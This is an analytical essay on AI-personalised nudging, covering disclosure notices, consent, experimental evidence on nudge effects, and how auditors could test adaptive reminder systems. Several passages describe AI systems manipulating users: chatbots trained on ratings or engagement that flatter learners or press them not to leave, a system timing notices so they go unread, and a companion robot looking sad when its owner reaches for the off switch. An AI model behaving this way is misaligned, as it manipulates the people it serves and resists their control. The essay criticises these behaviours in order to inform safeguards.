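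AI might help with part of this problem. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* explores whether personalisation could help nudgers identify what individuals want and choose suitable techniques, so that nudges serve people's own goals. This is promising if the system asks people about their goals. If it learns only from their behaviour, it will classify a girl who accepts the bonus every night as wanting to keep playing. Children pose a further problem because their own judgement is what adults are least willing to rely on.

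An autonomy target would focus on how the nudge works. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich, 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). On this view, a nudge can wrong someone without harming her. If the studio secretly made matches duller after 11 p.m. and its players went to bed earlier, the change would pass a welfare test and probably a neutrality test, but it would fail an autonomy test because the players would think they had just lost interest.

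Not every nudge has this fault. Sunstein (2024) points out that a GPS promotes human agency because it helps drivers reach a destination they have already chosen. The studio could do something similar by letting players choose when to stop and reminding them at that time. This may be the best available design for adults, but respecting autonomy isn't enough when a 13-year-old chooses 3 a.m.

Rights are the most natural target when children are involved, and human rights are also among the P7008 group's principles. The framework relies heavily on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, and Ganapini's definition of harm includes rights violations. The advantage over neutrality is that rights belong to individuals, so the studio couldn't justify one child's exhaustion by pointing to another's improved reading. Mill's principle of liberty wouldn't help the studio either, because in *On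 Liberty* (1859) he limited it to adults and accepted that children need protection from their own actions.

But rights are poorly suited to judging small harms. Losing ten minutes of sleep one night violates nobody's rights, and most of a game's effects on its players are on that scale. The rights can also conflict. The framework lists health and safety among a child's interests, but also privacy and the freedom to form their own views. To protect a 14-year-old's sleep, the studio would need to know his age and how late he plays, and might have to tell his parents. A 17-year-old could reasonably object to all of this.

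## Telling users and letting them refuse

A company that can't show its nudges leave people no worse off may still argue that people knew about the nudges and could refuse them. The P7008 group's principles of transparency and opt-in consent rely heavily on this defence.

In *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, Ganapini and Panai suggest features that an auditor could look for on the screen: a red light or similar sign that a system is nudging, notices about the effects of nudging, alerts for parents and a form for reporting problems. They also say profiling should be off by default unless the company has examined and justified it.

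These safeguards work only if people take in the notice and can use it to resist the nudge. Studies have found that neither condition holds reliably.

### What a notice can tell someone

In the language app, an AI system chooses and times practice reminders for each learner. When she signs up, a learner might read, "We use AI to encourage you to practise." She can choose another app if she dislikes the idea, but six months later she probably won't connect that sentence with the reminder on her phone.

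A label on the reminder could read, "This message is meant to get you to open the app." She can then discount that message. An explanation could add, "We sent it now because you often start a lesson when we write after 9 p.m." Only the explanation reveals that the system has been learning her habits. She might also learn something useful from it, such as that she tends to give in when she is tired.

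P7008's transparency principle seems to require only the sentence at sign-up. The framework's red light comes closer to a label on each message, but none of the framework's questions about the interface covers why a particular person received a particular nudge. The light would work less well in a feed that reorders itself constantly, because it would always be on and people would soon stop noticing it. If a system generates its own nudges, the company may not know when to switch the light on.

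A notice about who is behind a nudge should cover whose interest the nudge serves as well as who sent it. A learner knows which company runs the language app, but she may not know that a message about her progress is there to protect next month's revenue.

Ganapini and Panai also suggest telling children when their behaviour departs from what is normal. A notice such as "You've played an hour longer than usual" could help the boy playing the football game at midnight. But if the game has offered him late bonuses for a year, playing at midnight is usual for him, and no notice will appear. The system would have to compare his play with his habits before the bonuses began, or with a bedtime he chose himself.

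Parents would receive similar alerts, adapted to the child's age, with advice. A weekly message that a 13-year-old played past midnight three times, each time after a bonus offer, gives a parent something to discuss with him. But it also leaves the parent to deal with a problem that the studio could solve by using the same information to stop sending him the offers.

### Experiments with disclosed nudges

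The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If so, a company would have to choose between telling users about a nudge and keeping it fully effective.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with an advance directive, a form on which people record the treatment they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average, and their choices were hypothetical. The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. They were randomly given a form with answers already ticked to favour either comfort or a longer life. Some learned about this before they filled in the form and others only afterwards.

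Among people who didn't yet know about the default, 46.9% of answers about five specific treatments favoured comfort on the comfort form and 30.2% did on the other form, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people who had read the warning, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. So the default had less effect on people who knew about it, but more than half of the effect remained.

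Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing pre-ticked. People who had only just heard about the defaults still differed by 11 points, depending on which form they had seen first. This result counts against any safeguard that relies on telling people afterwards and letting them choose again.

In an experiment published in 2018, Hendrik Bruns and his colleagues gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and let them donate some of it to retire carbon emission licences. Without a default, students gave €1.82 on average. With a button for donating a default amount of €8, they gave €2.95, although few of them pressed it. When the screen also warned them that the default might influence their decision, they gave €3.04. Neither this warning nor telling them that the default was meant to encourage higher donations made a significant difference compared with the default alone.

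However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, such as a warning that weakened the default by a third. The team calculated that it had about a 79% chance of detecting a €1.15 difference between the warned and unwarned groups. The default had added roughly that much, so the experiment would probably have detected a warning that cancelled its effect.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared under two corrections for publication bias but grew under a third. It also disappeared when the team included only studies with a no-nudge control group. About 88% of the results came from defaults, and only two of the studies took place outside the laboratory or the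 internet. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that disclosing a default seldom weakens it much, but little evidence about other kinds of nudge.

One reason may be that many people don't take in the disclosure. In several studies covered in *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure they had been shown. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. So an experiment meant to compare people who know about a nudge with people who don't may compare two groups that each include some people who know.

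A notice can also act as a nudge. "Please note that this option helps our research" is both a disclosure and a request. Michaelsen calls the combination a "double nudge", and in one experiment the notice alone had a somewhat larger effect than the default it described. Participants in these studies often came from online panels, where researchers approve their work and payment, and the most common task was to do the researcher a small favour. A shopper has much less reason to go along with a nudge once she has noticed it.

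### Why a disclosed nudge can still work

When a nudge works just as well after disclosure, the company will naturally conclude that its users approve, because they knew what it was doing and went along with it. An auditor could conclude from the same figures that the notice failed to protect anyone.

Some evidence supports the company's view. Michaelsen suspects that people's reactions depend on whether the nudge fits their own values and interests. In an experiment by Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, disclosure made people less likely to accept preselected luxury features in a flat, but not preselected green ones. In another experiment, disclosure weakened a nudge towards a risky lottery. People can apparently act on a notice when they have a reason to. However, a good cause doesn't guarantee approval. In a third experiment, 50% of people gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity when the default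 was disclosed, compared with 62% when it wasn't.

The advance directive results support the auditor. The researchers assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have wanted much the same treatment on average, and the 10-point gap that remained after the warning can't reflect what they already wanted. Participants also couldn't have taken the ticks as expert advice, because the warning explained that other people's forms had the opposite answers ticked. Perhaps some had no firm view about dialysis or feeding tubes and were content to accept either answer. Around 80% preferred comfort as their overall goal, and the defaults made no difference to that choice with or without a warning. This suggests settled preferences protect people better than warnings do.

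A company can separate the two explanations by asking people what they want before it nudges them. If a learner has told the language app that she wants to practise every day and she opens it after a clearly labelled reminder, she is probably glad of the reminder. If she has said she wants to pay monthly but still ends up on the preselected annual plan, the label beside the box hasn't protected her. Both results would count as successes if the company measured only how many people accept the nudge.

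### Labels on persuasion by AI

Chatbots persuade people with arguments as well as nudges, and a popular proposal is to label AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policies moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the readers who saw a label naming an AI or a human author, 94.6% believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how much readers changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

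Labels do no better in conversation. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Inattention can't explain the result here, because 97.8% of people remembered the label. The results also rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did reduce persuasion.

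This difference makes sense, because a reader who learns that an argument is meant to change her mind has a reason to look for what it leaves out, while learning that a machine wrote it gives her no particular reason to think it is bad. Even if every screen labelled the app's tutor "AI", a learner might never suspect that its reply to her goodbye was meant to keep her talking.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, covers a study in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measured, since a reader can rate an argument as weak and still shift towards it. The survey also includes experiments in which the penalty for AI authorship was minimal when the messages matched the recipient's personality. If that holds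 more widely, labels will have the least effect on the personalised messages that P7008 and ISO/IEC 25029 most need to address.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping, which is closer to the usual commercial case. Only 22.3% of the people a chatbot was trying to steer reported noticing any bias. Some participants saw explicit labels like those in online shops. When the researchers later revealed everything the chatbot had been doing, the sales rate in the labelled group fell by 5 percentage points, nearly the same drop as among people who had seen no label. If the labels had worked, the full explanation should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group.

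### Consent, and what it can cover

Under P7008, users opt in through a licence. This at least lets them decide before the nudging starts, and the lingering effect of the defaults in the advance directives suggests that this is the right time. Ganapini and Panai's rule that profiling should be off by default also puts the decision first, and it makes good use of the power of defaults.

Asking for consent once for each purpose is a reasonable compromise between asking before every nudge and asking once in a licence. If the language app asked before every nudge, learners would see several requests a day and would soon tap whatever dismissed them. A single request in a licence would have to be worded so broadly that agreeing to it would mean very little. With consent for each purpose, a learner could accept practice reminders and refuse renewal offers, and the company would ask again only if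 it wanted to use new data or pursue a new goal. Labels on individual messages could then inform her without requiring a response.

Consent is harder to obtain for nudges that don't exist yet. Nobody could have told the app's learners in advance about the easier lessons before a payment, because the system came up with them on its own. But a company can still describe limits in advance. It could ask a learner to let the system vary the time of her reminders between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., at most once a day, to help her reach the weekly target she has set, without using her billing date. The easy week before renewal would then breach the agreement, even though easy weeks aren't listed in it.

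Some people might prefer not to be told when they are being nudged. In *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, Calboli imagines a man with obesity who relies on a robot to help him lose weight and believes that any disclosure would stop the nudges from working. He asks the robot to keep them secret and makes the request irrevocable. Calboli compares this to selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought nobody should be free to do. The secrecy seems much easier to defend than the irrevocability. The man could agree not to hear about each nudge as it happens and still keep the right to read a full record later or to end the arrangement at any time.

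Calboli also points out that a robot could learn which mixture of nudging and disclosure works best on each person. A robot with a benevolent goal might learn to explain things when the user has time to listen, but one that optimises for sales could learn to show its notices when the user is least likely to read them. The notice would then be part of the choice architecture, so a standard should not let the learning system control its wording, timing or position.

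Robots' nudges are also hard to disclose in practice, because many of their cues can't be labelled. If a companion robot looks sad when its owner reaches for the off switch, a spoken notice that the expression is a nudge would come too late and sound very odd. The careers robot's nudge is spread over many conversations, so there is no single moment to disclose it. A robot can also nudge when it isn't present, for example by rearranging the food in a pantry. Constant announcements would be tiresome, and Calboli worries that they could spoil the relationship between the person and the robot.

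For cues like these, the notice has to come before or after the nudge. The careers robot could tell a student about its nudge at the start, and judging by the experiments with defaults, she wouldn't necessarily discount everything it said afterwards. The pantry robot could keep a list of what it moved and why, with a way to reverse each change. The sad look can't be undone, so the robot's owner would need a setting that turns off emotional expressions around the switch.

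The way to opt out needs as much attention as the notice. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies from companion chatbots still work when there is an exit button on the screen. Letting users leave the product is also a poor substitute for letting them turn off its nudges. A learner should be able to stop the personalised reminders and keep her lessons, without having to click through a coupon and two confirmation screens.

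### A notice that a tester can check

Many apps have a notice along the lines of "We may use AI to personalise your experience." A tester can confirm that the sentence is there, but very little else, because it names no nudge and would be true of almost any product. For the practice reminder, the language app could replace it with this:

> This reminder is meant to get you to start a lesson. Our AI system sent it now because you often practise after reminders at this hour. We earn money when you stay subscribed. **Turn off AI-timed reminders.**

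Each part of the new notice can turn out to be false. A standard could require it beside every AI-timed reminder and set out tests like these, with thresholds that are only illustrative here:

| What to test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Compares the log of AI-timed reminders with what appears on 50 test accounts | Any reminder without the notice |
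| Purpose | Checks which goal the system optimises for | The system pursues renewals and the notice mentions only lessons |
| Reason | Gives test accounts different practice histories | The stated reason stays the same when the real one changes |
| Understanding | Asks new users what the reminder is for, what chose its timing and how to stop it | Fewer than 80% answer all three questions correctly |
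| Refusal | Taps the link and follows the account for a month | It takes more than one tap, another AI-timed reminder arrives, or the learner loses access to lessons |

Under the purpose test, if the company's engineers trained the system to increase renewals, the first sentence of the notice is misleading, and the company must change either the sentence or the system. The understanding test would be hard to pass, because few people in Michaelsen's studies could answer questions about a notice they had just seen. A company might have to rewrite the text several times, which is a good reason to test it on users before release.

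The tester should also measure whether the notice helps people act on their own wishes. To do this, the tester asks learners how often they want to practise, then randomly shows some of them the reminder with the notice and others the reminder without it. It doesn't matter if learners who want daily practice respond equally often in both groups. But the notice should lead more of the learners who want to cut down to ignore the reminder or switch it off. If it doesn't, the company needs a stronger safeguard than a notice.

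## How a personalised sequence differs from the nudges in it

A learner could receive thirty practice reminders in a month, each with an accurate notice, and still not know their combined effect on her. An assessor who examines the reminders one by one can't tell either, because the combined effect depends on how many the learner gets, in what order, and how much the system has learned about her. The size of that effect is hard to establish because most of the research is about single nudges.

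### How the system learns what to send

A system of this kind repeats four steps. It observes something about a person, picks a nudge, records what the person does next and uses the record to adjust its rule for choosing.

Computer scientists have a name for each part. In the language app, the *state* is the information the system has when it makes a choice, such as the time of day, the length of the learner's streak and which earlier reminders she acted on. The *action* is what the system does, either sending one of twelve messages or sending nothing. The *reward* is a number the system is designed to maximise, for example 1 if she starts a lesson within the hour and 0 if she doesn't. It isn't a reward for the learner. The *policy* is the rule that matches an action to each state.

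Suppose the system has warned 20 learners with similar records that they were about to lose a streak, and 4 of them started a lesson. It estimates the warning's success rate at 20%. It then sends the warning to this learner, she starts a lesson, and the estimate rises to 5 in 21, or nearly 24%. If no other message has a higher estimate, the policy now favours the warning for learners like her. The system also has to send her other messages from time to time as experiments, because it can't estimate the effect of a message it never sends.

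A *contextual bandit* is a method for optimising the next response. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to find the best one while playing. A plain bandit looks for the one action that works best for everybody, while a contextual bandit also considers who the person is. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compares the two in online tutoring, where the contextual version adapts its help to features such as a student's current ability and average response time.

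*Reinforcement learning*, in the narrower sense that excludes bandits, maximises a sum of rewards over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The two methods can choose differently from the same information. Suppose the streak warning gives a 30% chance of a lesson tonight but annoys the learner, so that her chance tomorrow is only 10%. A gentler message gives a 25% chance on both days. The bandit sends the warning because it gives the higher chance tonight. With γ set to 1, reinforcement learning sends the gentler message, because it gives 0.50 expected lessons over the two days and the warning gives 0.40.

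In that example, planning over a longer period also suits the learner, but only because the system is rewarded for lessons. If it were rewarded for renewals, the same method could send her friendly messages for weeks because they make her more likely to accept an offer just before a payment. An assessor who measured only what each message did in the following hour would see several weeks of pleasant messages and one ordinary offer, and would miss the effect of the messages on her response to the offer.

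A bandit doesn't plan ahead like this, but it still produces a personalised sequence, because each response changes the state it uses to choose the next nudge. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* describes an AI system as tuning both the frequency and order of nudges, and either method can do both.

### First illustration: 62 billion sequences

This illustration and the next two use invented numbers to show what can follow from simple assumptions. The evidence that follows gives some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

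The language app sends one of twelve reminders on each of ten evenings and can repeat them, so there are 12¹⁰, or 61,917,364,224, possible sequences. If it can also skip evenings, there are about 138 billion. A reviewer who spent one second on each of the 62 billion would need nearly 2,000 years. Even a million learners would receive at most about one in every 62,000 of those sequences.

The policy is more complicated than any one sequence because it determines what to send after every possible series of responses. If the system records only whether the learner did a lesson each evening, the policy has to specify a message for 1,023 different situations over the ten evenings, compared with ten for a funnel that designers wrote for everyone.

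A company can control these sequences even though nobody can approve them one at a time. Many are nearly identical. If all that mattered was how many times each message appeared, regardless of order, there would be 352,716 combinations, which a computer could easily check. The company can also approve limits that hold for every sequence, such as no more than three streak warnings in ten evenings, and programmers can enforce these limits without listing the sequences.

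Setting the right limit still requires knowing how three streak warnings in ten evenings affect a person, and nobody can learn that just by reading the warning.

### Second illustration: small effects that persist or fade

Suppose the app promotes its annual plan, and each message multiplies a learner's odds of buying it by 1.1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a learner with a 10% chance of buying has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. One message raises those odds to 0.122, which is a chance of 10.9%. Few people would worry about an increase of less than one percentage point.

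If the effects persist, thirty messages multiply the odds by 1.1³⁰, or about 17.4. The odds become 1.94, and the chance is 66%.

Suppose instead that the effect of every earlier message shrinks by a fifth each time a new one arrives. The latest message counts in full, the one before it counts for 0.8, the one before that for 0.64, and so on. However many messages the app sends, their total effect never exceeds that of five new ones. Since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61, the chance levels off at about 15%.

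| Messages sent | Chance of buying if effects persist | Chance if earlier effects shrink by a fifth each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 14.5% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 15.1% |
| 30 | 66.0% | 15.2% |

The first message has the same effect in both columns, so testing a single message can't distinguish a system that barely influences people from one that persuades most of them. If the effects persist, the message's effect also grows, from 0.9 percentage points at the start to about 2.4 once the learner's chance is near 50%.

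The available evidence is closer to the last column. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) cites HeartSteps, a trial in which prompts suited to people's circumstances immediately increased their step counts, although the gains diminished over time. In *Adaptive User Journeys in Pharma E-Commerce with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most of a nudge's effect on spending came in the week it arrived, and users who had received the same kind of nudge in an earlier experiment were less likely to respond well. There were also signs of delayed effects, which a company would miss if it stopped measuring after a week.

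In the table, old messages wear off, but each new one works as well as the first. The company does worse if people also respond less to nudges they have seen before, because new messages then weaken too and the chance of buying can drift back down towards 10%.

Some effects last more than a few weeks. *NudgeRank* (2024), a study of personalised health nudges, found that people who received them daily took 6.17% more steps on average than people who received none, and the difference was significant in each of the twelve weeks. A company could easily overstate such a result by reporting instead that, in the same study, participants who opened three or more nudges walked 78% further than those who opened none. Active people may simply be more inclined to open messages about walking.

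Fading also matters less when a learner only has to agree once, because a year's subscription stays paid for after the nudge's effect has gone. If she has a 1% chance of buying the annual plan on any evening, there is a 26% chance that she buys it within thirty evenings. If a nightly message multiplies that evening's odds by 1.1 and has no effect the next day, the chance rises to 28%. The increase is modest, but it is about twenty times what one message achieves.

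### What a typical nudge achieves

The multiplier of 1.1 is roughly in line with the best evidence on single nudges. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The average nudge increased the behaviour it targeted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8% relative to the level without the nudge. The message in the illustration raises a 10% chance to about 10.9%, a relative increase of 9%. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 percentage points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the two samples to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

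Pooled estimates from published studies vary even more. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. The corrected data gave 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed those data with a method that allows for unpublished failures, and the average fell to 0.04. It was 0.11 when the reanalysis used only the most precise result from each study.

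The title of Maier and colleagues' paper slightly overstates their results. Their main analysis favoured neither the presence nor the absence of an overall average effect, and the version with the most precise results gave weak evidence for an effect. They also found that effects varied in almost every area they examined, and they accept that some nudges might work even where the average is zero.

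Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) examines that variation. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. But the same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot, so the data can't show which explanation is right. By the post's calculation, even the method used by Maier and colleagues implies an average effect of 0.26 among the nudges that work in the intended direction.

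The objection to relying on an average near zero is sound, but the original estimate still seems too high because other evidence also points to smaller effects. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an average effect of 0.23 in preregistered studies. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses and estimated an effect of 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, although it covered incentives and training as well as nudges.

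For a company, the spread of nudge effects matters at least as much as the average. Szaszi and colleagues report that, after allowing for publication bias, 95% of effects should lie between −0.92 and 1.08, and that experts can't reliably predict where a new one will fall. In one of their examples, people who were given a colonoscopy appointment by default were less likely to attend than people who had to book their own. A company that can't predict which nudges will work has a good reason to have a system test them by trial and error.

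### Third illustration: choosing for each person

If some nudges work better than others, that is a reason to test them and send everyone the best one. Personalising helps only if different nudges work best on different people.

Ten reminders could each have no effect on average, yet make some learners more likely to do a lesson and others less likely. Suppose each reminder's effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a learner's response to one reminder didn't predict her response to another. A trial of any single reminder would find no average effect. But a system that knew every learner's responses could send each of them the reminder that worked best on her. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the system would make learners about 3 percentage points more likely to do a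 lesson, on average.

The 3-point gain in the illustration is a best case, because it assumes that responses are unrelated and that the system knows them all. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, explain why neither is likely. People who respond to one text message tend to respond to others, so the choice between messages matters less. The gain is 1.54 × σ × √(1 − ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of responses and ρ is the correlation between a person's responses to any two reminders. A correlation of 0.75 reduces the gain from 3 points to 1.5.

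The system also has to estimate each response from limited data. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, as large as the real differences, it will often pick the wrong reminder, and the original gain of 3 points falls to 2.2. With both the correlation and the errors, the gain is 0.7 points.

Shchetkina and Berman then looked at two large experiments on text messages about flu vaccination. In one, Walmart customers each received one of 22 messages. In the other, patients of two American health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, each received one of 19. Each experiment also had a comparison group that received no message. In both experiments, the messages raised vaccination rates by about 2 percentage points on average. Choosing a message for each person would have improved on the best single message by 4% among the Walmart customers and 18% among the patients.

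The difference seems to be due mainly to data. The Walmart experiment was nine times larger, but it recorded 12 facts about each person or their area, while the other recorded 22, including whether patients had been vaccinated before. However, Shchetkina and Berman calculate that further improvement would come most easily from using messages that differ more in how they work.

Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, provide the clearest cases in which personalisation added little. Their test compares the best personalised policy they can learn from past data with the best single option for everyone. They applied it to nudges meant to help people finish online courses, using data on 199,517 participants in 247 courses. Personalising the nudges would have changed completion by 0.18%, plus or minus 0.26%, so they couldn't rule out zero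 effect, and any benefit would be very small. They also found no significant benefit in a trial of depression treatments.

The result was different for jokes. Li and Brunskill took the ten highest-rated jokes from a public dataset and used each person's ratings of 90 other jokes to choose among them. Personalising raised the average rating by 0.134 on a five-point scale, a small gain but clearly more than chance would explain. For the online courses, they had only six facts about each participant.

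Data may not fully explain the difference, because people's taste in jokes probably varies more than their reasons for dropping out of a course. Still, the flu and joke results both suggest that personalising works better when a system has relevant information about someone's past behaviour. The language app records every reminder a learner receives and what she does next, so after a year its data would be closer to the joke ratings than to six facts. Restricting which data the system can use may therefore limit its influence more than editing its messages would.

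Personalising can also give worse results. Shchetkina and Berman cite earlier work in which machine-learning targeting performed between 31% worse and 15% better than the best single option, depending on the data. A company that assumes its system must outperform a simple rule could be harming its own results as well as its users.

These calculations don't establish how powerful a sequence can be. Both teams used past experiments in which each person received a single nudge or treatment or, for the jokes, had already rated them all. Nobody in the flu experiments received a second message that depended on their response to the first. Li and Brunskill also point out that their test isn't suited to extremely large sets of options, such as advertisements that generative AI writes for individuals.

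That limitation is becoming more important. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* notes that most bandit systems choose from a small, fixed set of templates, and it combines a contextual bandit with a language model to adapt the wording. If the language app did the same, it would no longer be limited to twelve messages. A language model could also write messages that differ more in how they work, which Shchetkina and Berman think would help most. The extra messages might not be effective, though, and the system would have more to learn about each one.

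### Steering people through order and timing

The most direct evidence that a sequence can have an effect that its individual nudges can't comes from a laboratory study. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained systems to steer people in three simple games.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. Some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The system was meant to make people prefer one of the squares, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could only control when each reward was available.

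Learning this by trial and error on real people would have taken far too long. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice, using the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network against this simulated player. The second network received a summary of the player's history, chose where to put the rewards, and earned a point each time the player chose the target.

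When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70% of the time. The system had learned to place rewards on the target when people were likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to pick that one. After a few early rewards, people kept returning to the target even when it gave rewards only occasionally. If they switched to the other square, the system briefly placed more rewards on the target.

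An auditor who counted the rewards would have found 25 on each side and might have called the game fair, because the bias came entirely from the order of the rewards.

The system also depended on a good model of the people it was steering. When the researchers tested it on a simple learning program instead of the human-like model, the program chose the target only 55% of the time. A system that steers one group may have much less effect on one that learns differently.

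The third game shows how a system can benefit from planning across rounds. In each of ten rounds, a person could invest up to 20 units with the system, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. One version of the system aimed to make as much money as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. A bandit that maximised its earnings in each round would have had no reason to be generous at the start. Another version aimed to equalise the two sides' earnings and also began by building trust, so a player could not have told from early generosity alone which version she was facing.

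The 70% figure shouldn't be applied to apps, because the players were online workers making choices worth a cent, with no prior reason to prefer either square. The comparison figure of 50% is what equal rewards might suggest, not a result from a control group. No group played against a well-designed fixed sequence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from adapting to each person. In the remaining game, a test of attention, the system didn't adapt to individuals. It rearranged the same items for everyone, and average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. Dezfouli described the research as theoretical in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked.

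Commercial systems have had much less control. In *Adaptive Behavioral AI* (2024), a bandit chose which pharmacies to nudge about products they seldom ordered. The nudges had a small positive effect on spending, which levelled off once users were used to them. The bandit nudged an average of 26% of its users in the first experiment and 70% in the second. The second figure may partly be due to chance, because many of the biggest spenders happened to be in the nudged group early on, and the bandit may have credited the nudges with purchases those customers would have made anyway.

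This failure is as relevant to an assessor as successful manipulation is. A system that learns from chance results can send people more and more nudges that do nothing, and the nudges will appear to work in its own records.

Chatbots are an intermediate case. They can vary what they say more than a bandit algorithm with a few templates can, and they can respond to everything a person types. The shopping study *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested persuasion within a conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect would grow, fade or provoke resistance over months of use.

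Companies can also train language models on users' reactions. The action is then a whole reply, and the reward may be a thumbs-up or another minute of conversation. Neither measures whether the reply was good for the person. A learner may highly rate a tutor that praises her poor Spanish, and training on such ratings would make praise more likely for everyone, including learners who want correction. Rewarding longer conversations could similarly produce replies that press users to stay when they say goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues found in companion chatbots. In both cases, the company would have chosen the reward without choosing the behaviour that resulted.

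The evidence supports moderate concern. A typical nudge has a small effect, repeated nudges tend to wear off, and personalising them often adds little. The laboratory results show that timing alone can produce a large bias when the stakes are low and the system controls what people experience. An app with years of data on someone, messages written by a language model and a reward tied to revenue is closer to those conditions than a health service that sends one text about a flu vaccine, though nobody has yet measured how close.

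### Was there a gap in standards?

In the introduction to *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), Ganapini and Panai write that "few standards are presently able to address" the risk of personalised sequences. They make this claim just after mentioning P7008 and the European project, and they don't list the standards they examined or explain what would count as addressing the risk. Panai was editing the European draft at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he and Ganapini also present their framework as a way to fill the gap.

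The claim was still plausible. With neither nudging standard finished, a company could have used a general AI risk procedure instead, but such a procedure can stop at approving twelve messages, measuring the effect of one message or measuring the average effect on all users. In the three illustrations, the first check would have missed 62 billion sequences, the second a rise from 10% to 66%, and the third a gain of 3 points from reminders that seemed to have no effect.

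To address personalised sequences usefully, a standard would have to make the company assess the policy that selects the nudges, including the data it uses and the reward it is designed to maximise. It would also have to cover effects that build up in one person over time. The new description of P7008 and the headings of the ISO/IEC draft both mention monitoring, but neither shows whether a company has to follow individual users over time. IEEE 7014.1 addresses one cumulative effect, emotional dependency, but only in recommendations about AI companions and similar partners.

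The 2023 claim still holds for finished standards on nudging, since none exists. Whether it will hold for the two drafts depends on clauses that their committees can still change.

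## Testing and monitoring a personalised sequence

Nobody at the language app can approve 62 billion sequences of reminders one by one. But the company can limit what the system may do, record what it did, and compare the learners it nudged with similar learners it did not nudge. A standard could require all three measures, but it would also have to cover how they are carried out, because a company can do each of them in a way that finds nothing.

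### Limits to set before launch

The company should assess the rule that selects the nudges as well as the nudges themselves. Before launch, a reviewer can feed the system invented learner histories and compare what it sends to, for example, inactive learners with different payment dates. Choosing the histories is the hard part, because if they all describe typical learners, the reviewer will miss anything the system does only to unusual ones.

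What the system is rewarded for matters most. Rewarding lessons instead of renewals removes the incentive to stop messaging learners before a payment. But rewarding every lesson started may lead the system to steer learners towards two-minute lessons that teach them nothing. Rewarding progress on a monthly test would be closer to what learners want, but the system would learn very slowly because it would get only one result a month.

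Restricting the data can fail because one piece of data often reveals another. For example, a company might withhold the billing date from the system. Monthly subscribers usually pay on the day of the month they signed up, so a system with access to the sign-up date can still learn to treat the week before a payment differently. The reviewer therefore needs to test whether the messages vary with the billing date, even if the system doesn't receive that date.

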